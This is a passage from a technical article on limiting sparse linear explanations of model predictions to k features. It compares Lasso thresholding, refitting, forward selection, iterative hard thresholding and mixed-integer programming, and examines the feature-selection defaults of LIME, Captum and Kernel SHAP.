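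Top-k thresholding also needs a rule for ties, but near-ties are a more common problem. B's third and fourth coefficients are 0.40 and 0.38. If sampling adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the fourth outranks the third in about 39% of runs. One feature then disappears from the list and another appears at nearly full weight. Hastie and colleagues describe the same discontinuity in best subset selection, whose fitted values jump when a small change in the data changes the chosen set. At a fixed λ, the Lasso's fitted values change continuously with the data. A new feature enters with a weight near zero, so a change in which features the Lasso selects may barely change its predictions.

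### Refitting the weights

Refitting estimates the weights again on the selected features, without a penalty. For uncorrelated features, refitting undoes the shrinkage exactly. If the developer runs the Lasso on B with λ = 0.3, keeps three features and refits, the weights return to 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40, and the loss falls from 67% to 34%.

Refitting can also let the remaining features make up for deleted ones. In the duplicate example, top-2 thresholding of the ridge fit keeps x₃ and one of the copies, with weights of 0.6 and 0.5, which together explain 82% of the variance. Refitting raises the copy's weight to 1, and the explanation becomes exact.

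With a budget of one, refitting doesn't improve the same fit. Only x₃ remains, and it is uncorrelated with the deleted features, so its best weight is still 0.6 and it still explains 26%. Zhou (2010), in *Thresholded Lasso for high dimensional variable selection and statistical estimation*, splits the expected error of a refit into two parts. The first is the portion of the deleted features' contribution that no combination of the kept features can reproduce. The second comes from noise and grows with the number of features kept. Refitting finds the best weights for a given set of features, so only a different set can reduce the first part.

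Refitting can also change what a weight means. In the example with cancelling contributions, it changes the weight of x₁ from −0.6 to +0.2. The explanation then no longer does worse than predicting the average output, and it explains 18% of the variance (x₂ alone would explain 53%). The new weight is positive because inputs with a high x₁ also tend to have high x₂ and x₃, which raise the model's output. Raising x₁ alone lowers the output, so someone who reads the +0.2 as the effect of changing x₁ will get the direction wrong. Bühlmann and Mandozzi (2012), in *High-dimensional variable screening and bias in subsequent inference, with an empirical comparison*, derive bounds on the bias of least-squares weights estimated after selection.

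Removing all the shrinkage does not always help, because shrinkage also limits the effect of noise. In the earlier case of 100 irrelevant features whose estimated coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.15, the largest coefficient will typically be about 0.4. That is enough to displace A's third feature, and a refit on the same data would keep the coefficient at full size. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues with 70 observations and 30 features, the Lasso predicted better than best subset selection when the variance of the signal was 0.7 times that of the noise, but worse when the ratio was 2 and the features were uncorrelated.

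### The relaxed Lasso

*Relaxed Lasso* (Meinshausen, 2007) observes that the Lasso selects many irrelevant features when developers choose λ by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. A stronger penalty would remove these features, but it would also shrink the useful weights too much.

Meinshausen's solution uses one penalty to select the features and a second, which can be weaker, to fit their weights. According to RDocumentation's *relaxo* (2012), the page for Meinshausen's own software, this often gives sparser models that predict about as well or slightly better when there are many features.

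Hastie and colleagues use a simpler version that mixes the Lasso weights with the refitted ones:

w = γ w(Lasso) + (1 − γ) w(refit)

Setting γ = 1 gives the Lasso, and γ = 0 gives a full refit. For uncorrelated features, each surviving coefficient shrinks by γλ instead of λ. For B with λ = 0.39 and γ = 0.5, the weights are 0.255, 0.225 and 0.205. The loss is 48%, compared with 90% for the Lasso and 34% for top-3 thresholding.

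In their simulations, this version was the best method overall. It roughly matched the Lasso when noise was high and best subset selection when noise was low. Computing the fits for 100 values of λ and 10 of γ took less than a hundredth of a second with 500 observations and 100 features. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still treats it as a crucial benchmark.

But γ affects only the weights. The number of features still depends on λ, and the Lasso still chooses which features to include. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) argues that the relaxed Lasso inherits the Lasso's known weaknesses in selecting variables.

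### When thresholding a Lasso fit finds the right features

Sometimes the Lasso includes an irrelevant feature at every penalty strength that leaves anything active, and a cut can remove it. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where the two features are uncorrelated, and add a third feature, x₃, that has no effect on the output but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three have length 1. Because x₃ resembles the sum of the other two, its inner product with y is 1.2, compared with 1 for each of them, and it enters first. Once λ falls below 0.7, the solution is

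w₁ = w₂ = 1 − 1.43λ, w₃ = 0.71λ

As λ decreases, the irrelevant feature x₃ stays active until λ reaches zero, even though the data have no noise. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, so keeping the two largest and refitting recovers the exact model. At λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.36, so top-2 thresholding keeps x₃ and only one of the real features. The refitted model then explains 78% of the variance. The initial penalty therefore has to be weak enough for the real features to have the largest weights.

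This example violates what statisticians call the irrepresentable condition. When each irrelevant feature is regressed on the relevant ones, the coefficients must add up to between −1 and 1, after reversing the sign of any that belong to a relevant feature with a negative weight. For x₃ the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Meinshausen and Yu explain that without this condition, no choice of λ makes the Lasso reliably find the right features and signs, even with unlimited data. They prove that deleting the Lasso's small weights can reliably find them under a weaker condition, incoherent design, which limits how close small groups of features can come to being linearly dependent. The true nonzero weights must also be well above the threshold.

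Zhou's result holds even when some true weights are small. The procedure fits a Lasso, deletes weights below a threshold and refits the rest by least squares. Both the penalty and the threshold are proportional to σ√(2 log p / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p the number of features and n the number of observations. The value of this expression is roughly the largest coefficient that noise alone would produce. Zhou counts each feature whose true weight is above this level as 1, and each weaker feature as the square of the ratio of its weight to the level. Five strong features and twenty at half the level give a total of 5 + 20 × 0.25 = 10. With high probability, the procedure keeps fewer than twice this total, or fewer than 20 features in this example. The squared error of its weights is at most a constant multiple of log p times the error achievable by knowing in advance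 which features were worth including.

The main assumption is a restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out combinations of features that put most of their weight on a few features and still nearly cancel out. Two identical features x₁ and x₂ violate this condition because x₁ − x₂ is zero for every input.

In *The adaptive and the thresholded Lasso for potentially misspecified models*, van de Geer, Bühlmann and Zhou (2011) do not assume that the underlying model is linear, which matters here because the model behind an explanation rarely is. They compare each method with a sparse approximation to the best linear fit. Under similar eigenvalue conditions, thresholding and refitting gives prediction errors of the same order as the Lasso's, sometimes with far fewer irrelevant features. In one idealised example with equally correlated features, the Lasso selects every feature. The suitable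 threshold depends on properties of the data that are unknown in practice, so they recommend choosing it by cross-validation.

In all these results, the threshold depends on the noise, and it determines how many features are kept. A fixed budget of k features instead sets the threshold at the kth largest weight, regardless of the noise. If B's five similar coefficients are all well above the noise, these theorems support keeping all five, and a budget of three deletes two features that matter.

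## Ways to obtain exactly k features: search, constraints and direct solvers

A developer who needs exactly k features can keep the L1 penalty and search for a strength λ that leaves k features active, or drop the penalty and search directly for a good set of k features. Searching over λ is usually faster. The direct methods do not shrink the chosen weights, and the slowest of them can prove that no other set of k features fits better.

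### Following the path until k features are active

The regularisation path consists of straight segments, so an algorithm can compute it exactly without trying individual values of λ. It starts at λmax, where every weight is zero, and calculates how far λ can fall before the support changes. The support changes when an inactive feature's inner product with the residual reaches λ, or when an active weight reaches zero. The algorithm moves the active weights in a straight line to that point, adds or removes the feature, and repeats. It stops just before a (k + 1)th feature would enter, and the developer can then refit the weights. Each step takes about as much computation as adding one variable to a least-squares fit. LIME uses a search of this kind, called K-LASSO, to select its features.

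Features normally enter or leave one at a time, so a path that reaches seven features must have had five at some point. But if two features reach the threshold at the same λ, they enter together and the path can skip k. Such ties are more likely with binary features and few samples, because many of the inner products are then equal.

The search can also return fewer than k features. If the model's output depends on only three uncorrelated features, the path ends with three even if the developer asked for five. The number of samples also limits the number of features. With eight sampled inputs, the limit is seven, because a constant and seven features are enough to fit any outputs exactly.

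On some paths, the number of active features equals k more than once. In the earlier two-feature example, with y = (1, 1), x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.25), only x₁ is active in one range of λ and only x₂ in a lower range. After refitting, x₁ leaves a squared error of 1 and x₂ leaves 0.2. An algorithm that stops the first time it has one feature returns x₁, the worse choice. An algorithm that continued along the path and compared the refitted errors would avoid this.

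### Grids and bisection

Much software solves the Lasso only at a grid of penalty strengths. This is fast, but the solutions can skip some subset sizes, as Hastie and colleagues note. Suppose the grid has 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from λmax to λmax/10,000, so that each value is about 9% below the previous one. Prediction B has coefficients 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.02, so its first four grid values are 0.45, 0.410, 0.374 and 0.340. These give zero, two, four and five features, so no explanation on the grid has one or three features.

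Bisection searches for a λ that gives exactly k features. It starts with one λ that gives too many features and a larger one that gives too few, then tries the midpoint. A midpoint that gives too many features becomes the new lower end of the interval, and one that gives too few becomes the new upper end. To get three features for B, the search starts between 0 and 0.45. The midpoints 0.225 and 0.3375 both give five features, and the next, 0.394, gives three. Each Lasso fit halves the interval.

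Bisection works even if the count sometimes rises as λ rises. One end of the interval always has more than k features and the other has fewer, so if the count changes by one at a time, some λ in between must give exactly k. Bisection fails if two features enter together, or if the range of λ that gives k is too narrow for the solver to resolve. When several ranges give k, the starting interval determines which one the search finds. Some methods for training masks similarly adjust the penalty during training until the mask reaches a target size.

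### Why a price per feature also misses some budgets

A fixed penalty for each active feature can also make some feature counts impossible to obtain, as in the small regression from Tillmann and colleagues. Correlated features can cause this. For example, suppose an output and two features all have mean zero and length 1, and the features have correlations of 0.32 and 0.31 with the output and −0.75 with each other. Because the features tend to offset each other, neither predicts much alone, but together they predict well. The lowest squared error is 1.0 with no features, 0.9 with one and 0.2 with both, so no fixed penalty selects exactly one feature.

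No penalty per feature makes using exactly one feature the best choice. The penalty would have to be below 0.1 for one feature to beat none, and above 0.7 for one to beat both. Using both features is best when the penalty is below 0.4, and using none is best when it is higher.

More generally, a fixed penalty per feature can select k features only if the error with k features is no higher than a straight line between the errors at any smaller and any larger number of features. Here the line from 1.0 at zero features to 0.2 at two features passes through 0.6 at one feature, below the actual error of 0.9. Uncorrelated features never cause this problem, because each additional feature reduces the error by no more than the one before. For B, any penalty per feature between 0.38² and 0.40², or about 0.144 to 0.160, gives three features.

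The L1 penalty does produce a one-feature solution in the example with offsetting features, but only in a narrow range of λ. As λ decreases, the first feature enters at 0.32 and the second at about 0.314. Path following would find this range, but a grid with 9% steps could easily miss it.

### Forward selection

Forward selection starts with no features. At each step it tries every remaining feature, adds the one that reduces the squared error most, and refits all the weights. After k steps it has k features, with no λ to tune. An efficient implementation avoids refitting for every candidate. It removes from each remaining feature the part that the selected features can reproduce, then picks the feature whose remainder correlates most strongly with the output.

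Forward selection never removes a feature, so an early choice can make a later set worse. In the earlier example with y = x₁ + x₂, a third feature had a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two and no effect of its own. Forward selection picks this feature first because it alone explains 72% of the variance, more than either real feature does. With a budget of two, the method then adds one real feature and explains 78% of the variance, while the two real features together explain all of it.

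Such failures seem to make predictions only slightly worse on average. Hastie and colleagues found that forward selection and best subset selection predicted about equally well in all their simulations. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder had reported much worse results for forward selection in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*. Hastie and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's use of a formula (AIC), rather than separate validation data, to choose the number of features for forward selection. A developer with a fixed budget doesn't have to choose this number.

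### Iterative hard thresholding

Top-k thresholding cuts a fitted explanation once. Iterative hard thresholding repeats the cut and lets discarded features return. It starts from weights with at most k nonzero entries and then alternates two operations:

1. Take a gradient step, which adds xⱼᵀr/L to each weight, where r is the current residual and L controls the step size.
2. Apply top-k thresholding to the result.

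When the weights stop changing, the algorithm refits them on the selected features. An unselected feature can enter the set if it explains enough of the remaining error. Each round takes roughly one pass through the data per feature, plus a sort.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the error never rises if L is at least the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between features. With a slightly larger L, and apart from some degenerate cases, the support settles after finitely many rounds. Another round would not change the resulting weights, but they are not necessarily the best ones. In the example with y = x₁ + x₂, starting from zero selects the irrelevant feature and one real one, which gives the same 78% as forward selection. Starting close to the correct weights gives the exact solution.

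Random restarts help but may not be enough. Bertsimas and colleagues ran a variant of the algorithm from fifty starting points on data from 350 diabetes patients with 64 variables. It took about a second, and its squared error was 13–19% above the lowest they found by any method. On simulated data with 2,000 features and 30 observations, its error was 16–132% above the lowest.

### Mixed-integer programming

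Mixed-integer programming gives each feature a switch, zⱼ, that is either 0 or 1:

minimise ½‖y − Σ wⱼxⱼ‖² subject to −Mzⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ Mzⱼ and Σ zⱼ ≤ k

A weight must be zero if its switch is 0, and can take any value between −M and M if its switch is 1. The developer has to make M large enough to allow the best weights, or use a constraint that links weights and switches without M.

The solver first lets each feature's on/off switch take fractional values. This relaxed problem is convex, and its minimum is a lower bound on the error of any k-feature explanation. The solver then picks a fractional switch and solves the relaxed problem with it off and with it on, repeating this in each branch. It can discard any branch whose lower bound exceeds the best error found so far. When the lowest remaining bound meets that error, the solver has proved that its solution is optimal. If it stops early, the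 gap between that bound and the best error limits how much better another set of features could be.

Finding a good set of features often takes much less time than proving that it is the best. For the diabetes data with budgets of six and seven features, the solver found the optimum within seconds but needed another 10–20 minutes to prove it was optimal. Starting from the result of iterative hard thresholding made the search faster.

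Hastie and colleagues timed each method over a whole sequence of settings, either feature budgets of up to 50 or penalty strengths. They gave the mixed-integer solver at most three minutes per budget.

| Observations and features | Mixed-integer solver | Forward selection | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 | 3.43 s | 0.006 s | 0.002 s |
| 500 and 100 | about 120 min | 0.818 s | 0.009 s |
| 50 and 1,000 | about 126 min | 0.137 s | 0.011 s |
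| 100 and 1,000 | about 144 min | 0.277 s | 0.019 s |

The solver proved optimality for an average of about 18 of the 50 budgets with 100 features, but for fewer than two with 1,000 features, including the trivial budget of one.

### Explanations that match the model at one input

Koriche and colleagues use both mixed-integer programming and iterative hard thresholding to explain individual predictions. Besides limiting the number of features, they require the explanation to reproduce the model's output at the input it explains, as the loan explanation reproduced the 8% rate. For a model f, an input x and altered inputs z, the problem is

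minimise the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² subject to w·x = f(x) and ‖w‖₀ ≤ k

The model's output lies between −1 and 1. A constant term counts as one of the k features, so an explanation with k = 5 may contain four facts and a constant.

The matching condition matters because someone may use the explanation to judge similar cases. If two applicants have the same debt and credit history facts, the loan explanation gives them the same rate, but the model may not. The relevance error measures this difference by averaging ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over all altered inputs z to which the explanation assigns the same value as x.

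Koriche and colleagues prove that minimising the relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks with ReLU activations. The NP part comes from searching over sets of features, and the PP part comes from the counting needed to evaluate even one set, because the number of altered inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. They therefore minimise the fidelity error in the formula above, which they can estimate by sampling, although choosing the best set is still NP-hard.

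The matching condition also links the relevance error to the fidelity error. An altered input keeps each original feature value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), where a larger σ means smaller changes, so it keeps all the values used by a k-feature explanation with probability at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k. When it does, the explanation assigns it the same value as x. For every input with that value, w·z equals f(x), so the fidelity and relevance losses are identical. Because losses are never negative, the average over a group with probability P is at most the overall average divided by P. The relevance error is therefore at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the fidelity error, or 4.8 times for k = 5 and σ = 1.

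The iterative algorithm needs a modified second step. After each gradient step, it moves to the nearest weights that have at most k nonzero entries and match the model at x. In the worst case, its fidelity error on the sample can approach 1 + 81k cosh²(σ/2) times the optimum, or about 516 times for k = 5 and σ = 1. In the experiments, the error was much closer to the optimum.

Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets from the OpenML repository, half for classification and half for regression. The datasets covered subjects such as credit, housing and medicine, and had 12 to 1,652 yes-or-no features after conversion. For each network, the researchers explained ten predictions, 160 in total, with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 altered inputs. They compared their two solvers with LIME and with MAPLE, which uses a random forest to decide which inputs count as similar. They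 also compared them with a version of their own problem that replaces the limit of five features with an L1 norm of at most 5.

| Method | Active features | Matched the model at the explained input |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 5 | always |
| Iterative hard thresholding | 5 | always |
| LIME | 5 | never |
| MAPLE | 1 to 598, averaged by dataset | 16% of predictions |
| L1 norm of at most 5 | 13 to 1,413, averaged by dataset | always |

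MAPLE stayed within the budget on the medical charges data, using one coefficient, but averaged 598 on the cancer drug data. The L1 version's results are the clearest evidence that limiting total weight is a poor way to limit the number of features. A tighter bound would have given shorter explanations, though, so these results don't test a tuned Lasso.

LIME's average mismatch at the explained input ranged from 0.026 on the medical charges data to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the mismatch exceeded 1, which is half the distance between the two class labels.

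The two solvers had the same fidelity error to three decimal places on 12 datasets, and the iterative algorithm was at most 6% worse on the other four. The iterative algorithm took between 0.055 and 0.141 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. The mixed-integer solver, on an ordinary processor, proved optimality for every prediction with up to 69 features. With 149 or more features, it did so for only two of 60 predictions within the two-minute limit.

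LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the mixed-integer solver, such as 0.094 against 0.104 on the COMPAS criminal justice data. This advantage tended to grow with LIME's mismatch, with a correlation of 0.92. LIME's relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. It was 0.405 against 0.225 on Nomao, and 0.043 against 0.007 on credit approval.

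These results support the matching condition more than they support exact search. LIME differs from the two solvers both in how it selects features and in whether it has to match the model, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A path search with the same matching condition would show how much the better selection adds.

### When the L1 penalty predicts better

Convexity makes the L1 penalty fast, which matters for someone who needs thousands of explanations. Shrinkage also helps when the data are noisy.

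Best subset selection is highly sensitive to noise because it chooses the best-fitting of many candidate subsets and does not shrink the weights. If the output is pure noise and there are 100 uncorrelated features, selecting the best single feature uses between seven and eight degrees of freedom, whereas a Lasso fit with an average of one active feature uses one.

Bertsimas and colleagues found that best subset selection generally predicted better than the Lasso and used fewer features. In one simulation, however, the Lasso predicted best at the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Hastie and colleagues point out that the ratios in those simulations ranged from about 2 to 10. At those ratios, a perfect model would explain 67% to 91% of the variance, more than they consider typical of noisy observational data. They repeated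 the comparison with ratios from 0.05 to 6.

| Simulation | Where best subset selection overtook the Lasso | Variance a perfect model would explain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 observations, 10 features | ratio of about 1.22 | 55% |
| 500 observations, 100 features | ratio of about 0.42 | 30% |
| 50 or 100 observations, 1,000 features | often not reached by a ratio of 6 | – |

The first two crossover points are for moderately correlated features, five of which had equal effects. In the largest problems, the three-minute limit may have worsened best subset selection's results.

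Both studies chose each method's settings by how well the method predicted, so they did not compare explanations of equal length. In *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso* (2020), the published version of the second study, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani report that forward and best subset selection tended to use fewer features, especially when the signal was strong. The Lasso's advantage on noisy data therefore does not show that it would do better if every method were limited to five features.

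The outputs of an explained model usually contain no random noise, but a linear explanation cannot reproduce all of their variation. With few samples, the variation it misses acts much like noise. The developer can often reduce this effect by running the model on more inputs, which is not possible with a fixed set of observations. In tests on four datasets, Koriche and colleagues found that the relevance error of their explanations stopped improving after 1,000 to 5,000 inputs. Shrinkage is therefore most useful when each run of the model takes a lot of time or money.

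### Irrelevant features early on the path

Taking the first k features on the Lasso path assumes that the relevant ones enter first. Su, Bogdan and Candès prove in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015) that when a constant fraction of the features is relevant, however small, some irrelevant features enter before some relevant ones. This happens even if all the features are independent and the relevant ones have very strong effects. No λ can select nearly all the relevant features and also keep the share of irrelevant ones among those selected very small.

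Because of shrinkage, the Lasso can select irrelevant features before relevant ones. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 200 independent features, each with variance 1, and 800 other features have no effect. With 1,000 sampled inputs, a relevant feature has an average covariance of 1 with the output. An irrelevant feature has an average of zero, but chance correlations with the 200 relevant ones give it a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 20 of the 800 will therefore have a covariance above 1 in magnitude, and the Lasso can select them before many of the relevant features. As λ falls, the Lasso removes only part of each selected feature's contribution from the residual, and the rest still acts as noise when the algorithm compares the remaining features.

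If only five features were relevant, the standard deviation would be about 0.07 and the largest chance covariance would be around 0.24. The five relevant features would then almost certainly enter first.

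## LIME and Kernel SHAP: how the software sets explanation length

Most developers get their explanations from a software package, and its default settings determine how many features appear. LIME's defaults differ between packages and from the method in the original paper.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME explains one prediction at a time and needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

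1. Turn the input into on/off features. In a text, each word is either present or removed. In an image, each feature is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME either leaves visible or greys out.
2. Create altered versions of the input by choosing at random how many features to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the model on each version and record the probability of the class to explain.
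4. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the recorded probabilities, counting each squared error in proportion to its weight.

For text, D is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a review has 16 different words and σ is 0.25, a version missing one word gets a weight of 0.98, one missing seven gets 0.37, and one missing twelve gets 0.02.

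Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as a fidelity error plus a complexity penalty that is zero for up to K nonzero weights and infinite for more, which limits the explanation to at most K features. Solving this problem exactly would take too long, so they use an approximation called K-LASSO. It follows the Lasso path until it has K features, then re-estimates their weights by least squares. The L1 penalty therefore helps choose the features but does not shrink the final weights.

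"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, keeps K, the maximum number of features in an explanation, constant and leaves open whether it should vary with the reader or the input. With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

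Even a short list of features can expose a serious flaw in a classifier. One classifier in the LIME paper distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

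### What the lime package does instead

LIME's Python package offers several ways to choose features, including K-LASSO's path search. According to the LIME documentation, the default is "auto", which uses forward selection for budgets of up to six features. For larger budgets, it fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest absolute value of weight times feature value. The package then refits the model using only the chosen features, by default with ridge regression instead of least squares.

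LIME saves time by switching from forward selection to ranking the weights when asked for more than six features. Choosing six words out of 100 by forward selection takes 585 fits, whereas ranking the weights takes one. But because of the switch, the first six features can differ between a request for six and a request for seven. Koriche and colleagues gave LIME a budget of five in their comparison, so forward selection chose its features unless they changed the default.

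For tabular data, the default budget is ten features, so the package ranks features by weight times value. By default it also turns each numerical column into an on/off feature that is on when the altered value falls in the same quartile as the original. Every feature is therefore on in the input being explained, and the ranking depends only on the weights. The R version also switches selection methods at six features, but R-universe's *Package 'lime'* describes ranking by absolute weight alone. The two rankings can differ if the user keeps the columns numerical.

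LIME's feature budget is a maximum. For images it defaults to 100,000, which in practice keeps every superpixel. A separate function then displays five superpixels, by default chosen only from those that count in favour of the class, and doesn't refit the weights after this cut.

The choice of method matters because LIME alters inputs in a way that makes features correlated, even when the words are unrelated. Some altered versions keep most of the words and others keep few, so any two words tend to appear together. If LIME is equally likely to keep any number of words, the correlation between any two words is 1/3.

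Suppose that a model adds up 21 words to get a score. Twenty words raise it by about 0.4 each, and one lowers it by 3. The strong word tends to be present when many of the others are, and they hide its effect. Its correlation with the score is only −0.08, compared with 0.48 for each weak word. If the closeness weights are roughly equal, a budget of ten gives these results:

| Method | Words chosen | Variance explained |
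|---|---|---|
| K-LASSO, as in the paper | ten weak words | 57% |
| Forward selection | the strong word (third) and nine weak ones | 86% |
| Largest weights from a fit on all words | the strong word (first) and nine weak ones | 86% |

K-LASSO leaves out the word with by far the largest effect. Forward selection finds that word after two steps because it removes each chosen word's full contribution before looking for the next, whereas the Lasso removes only part of it. The package's default for ten features, which ranks them, also does better here than the paper's method. With duplicated features, the ranking can fail instead, as in the earlier ridge regression example.

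### Captum's fixed penalty

Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, has its own version of LIME. By default, it fits a Lasso with a fixed penalty strength, alpha, and returns the weights without refitting them. The source code sets alpha to 0.01, but Captum's *Lime* API page gives 1.0.

The page describes an older version, in which the parameter for the number of altered inputs was named "n_perturb_samples" instead of the current "n_samples". According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, which reproduces the release notes, version 0.3.0 added LIME and version 0.3.1 changed the parameter names. Version 0.4.0 lowered alpha from 1.0 to 0.01 because explanations often came back as all zeros.

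The reason for the zeros follows from the objective. Captum passes the problem to scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, and scikit-learn's *Lasso* minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖₁

where n is the number of altered inputs. Captum turns each feature on or off independently with probability one half, so each has a variance of 1/4. Let βⱼ be the effect of feature j, meaning the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. Its covariance with the output is then βⱼ/4. With enough samples and roughly equal closeness weights, the objective separates into one term per feature:

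⅛(wⱼ − βⱼ)² + α|wⱼ|

The solution is soft thresholding with a threshold of 4α:

wⱼ = sign(βⱼ) × max(|βⱼ| − 4α, 0)

Captum's default closeness weights are roughly equal. Each weight is exp(−D²/2), where D is the cosine distance between the original and altered inputs. Captum sets features that are off to zero, so D can't exceed 1 and the weights lie between 0.61 and 1. An altered image that keeps half of the original's sum of squared pixel values gets a weight of 0.96.

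If the output is a probability, an alpha of 0.01 removes every feature with an effect below 0.04 and shrinks the others by 0.04. An effect of 0.30 becomes 0.26, and an effect of 0.05 becomes 0.01. An alpha of 1.0 removes every feature, because it raises the threshold to 4 and an effect on a probability cannot exceed 1.

The old default would give an empty explanation for a probability even if the features were correlated or the sample was small. The Lasso leaves all the weights at zero unless at least one feature's covariance with the probability exceeds alpha. An on/off feature and a probability each have a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so their covariance is at most 0.25, and any alpha of 0.25 or more leaves every weight at zero.

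At 0.01 the length still depends on the model. If twenty words each raise a probability by 0.03, together they can move it from 0.2 to 0.8, but the explanation is empty. If a classifier instead outputs 1 when most of 301 words are present and 0 otherwise, each word has an effect of about 0.046, and all 301 stay in the explanation with a weight of about 0.006 each. In general, the squared effects of independent features on a probability add up to at most 1, so at most 624 features can have effects above 0.04. The default sets no other limit on the number of features.

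These figures assume many samples, but the default is 25. If the output has a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated effect of an irrelevant feature has a standard error of about 0.12, three times the threshold of 0.04. Taken one at a time, about 74% of irrelevant features would then pass the threshold. Reducing that to 5% would take about 860 samples.

Captum's tutorial *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification* allows a rough check of the formula. It divides a photograph of a room into four segments and explains why an image classifier predicts "television". An ordinary linear regression gives the television segment a weight of 2.85. A Lasso with an alpha of 0.08 gives it 2.53, a drop of 0.32, which matches 4 × 0.08 to two decimal places. The match is partly luck, because the regression used 40 random samples and the Lasso used all 16 combinations of segments.

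The weights can exceed 1 because the tutorial explains the classifier's raw score, or logit, instead of its probability. Even so, an alpha of 1.0 would probably have removed every feature, since 2.85 is below the threshold of 4. If the tutorial explained the probability, its own alpha of 0.08 would be too strong. A feature would need an average effect of more than 0.32 to survive, but removing the television from the full image only lowers the television's probability from 0.083 to 0.0065. A developer who adds a final layer to convert scores to probabilities could therefore lose the whole explanation without changing the classifier's decisions.

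### Kernel SHAP's options

Kernel SHAP also runs the model on altered inputs and fits a weighted linear regression, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over every order in which the features could be added. To treat a feature as missing, the software replaces its value with values from a background dataset. The Shapley values for an input must add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output.

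The SHAP package has a parameter called l1_reg that controls which features can have nonzero values:

| Setting | How it chooses features |
|---|---|
| "num_features(10)" | keeps ten top features (the number is adjustable) |
| "aic" or "bic" | balances fit against the number of features |
| a number | uses that number as alpha in scikit-learn's Lasso |
| "auto" (deprecated) | uses AIC if the samples cover less than 20% of possible feature combinations, otherwise keeps all features |

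AIC and BIC add a penalty for each active feature to a measure of error. The penalty per feature is 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of samples for BIC (about 7.6 with 2,000 samples), so BIC usually keeps fewer features. Neither penalty depends on how many features a person can read.

In every case the package uses the penalty only to select features, then estimates their values without it. A fixed alpha therefore doesn't shrink the reported values as it does in Captum. The threshold of 0.04 doesn't apply here either, because Kernel SHAP weights the feature combinations differently.

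Version 0.47.0 changed the default from "auto" to "num_features(10)". By default, the package runs the model on 2,048 altered inputs, plus two per feature. With 13 features, that covers about 25% of the possible combinations, so the old default kept every feature. With 14, it covers about 13%, so the old default used AIC to choose how many to keep. The new default keeps at most ten in both cases. Upgrading the package can therefore change the explanations for a model even if the developer changes no code.

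### Where the dropped contributions go

Limiting an explanation to ten features also changes the values assigned to those ten, because they must still add up to the full output difference. This effect is easy to calculate for an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate feature contributions.

Let cⱼ be the true contribution of feature j and φⱼ its reported value, with φⱼ = 0 for the dropped features. Both sets of numbers add up to the same total, so the differences cⱼ − φⱼ add up to zero. Kernel SHAP's regression weights depend only on how many features are present, not on which ones. With all combinations included, the squared error therefore reduces to a constant times

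Σ (cⱼ − φⱼ)²

The dropped features' share of this sum is fixed. If their contributions add up to R, the k kept features have to absorb R between them, and the error is smallest when they absorb equal amounts:

φⱼ = cⱼ + R/k

Suppose a prediction is 0.60 above average. Ten features contribute 0.03 each and thirty others contribute 0.01 each. With a limit of ten features, the package reports 0.06 for each of the ten, twice the true value, and zero for the rest.

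The equal split can also reverse a sign. If one of the ten kept features contributes −0.02 and the dropped features again add up to 0.30, that feature is reported as +0.01, and a reader would conclude that it raised the output when it lowered it.

Shapley values are also supposed to treat equal features equally. If eleven features contribute 0.10 each, the ten-feature limit gives ten of them 0.11 and the eleventh zero.

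LIME doesn't redistribute contributions in this way, because its weights don't have to sum to a fixed total. If the features are uncorrelated, refitting doesn't change the kept weights, and the intercept absorbs the average contribution of the rest. The list then visibly falls short of the prediction, whereas the ten SHAP values always add up exactly, however much the limit has removed. A developer can avoid the redistribution in Kernel SHAP by setting the number of features to the model's total and shortening the list only for display, with an extra line for the sum of the remaining values.

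### Do repeated runs choose the same features?

LIME draws new altered inputs each time it runs, so it can return a different list of features for the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples less weight. That can help if a linear model fits much better near the original input. But uneven weights also waste samples. For text, using their sampling scheme with a σ of 0.25, 5,000 weighted samples carry about as much information as 2,570 equally weighted ones.

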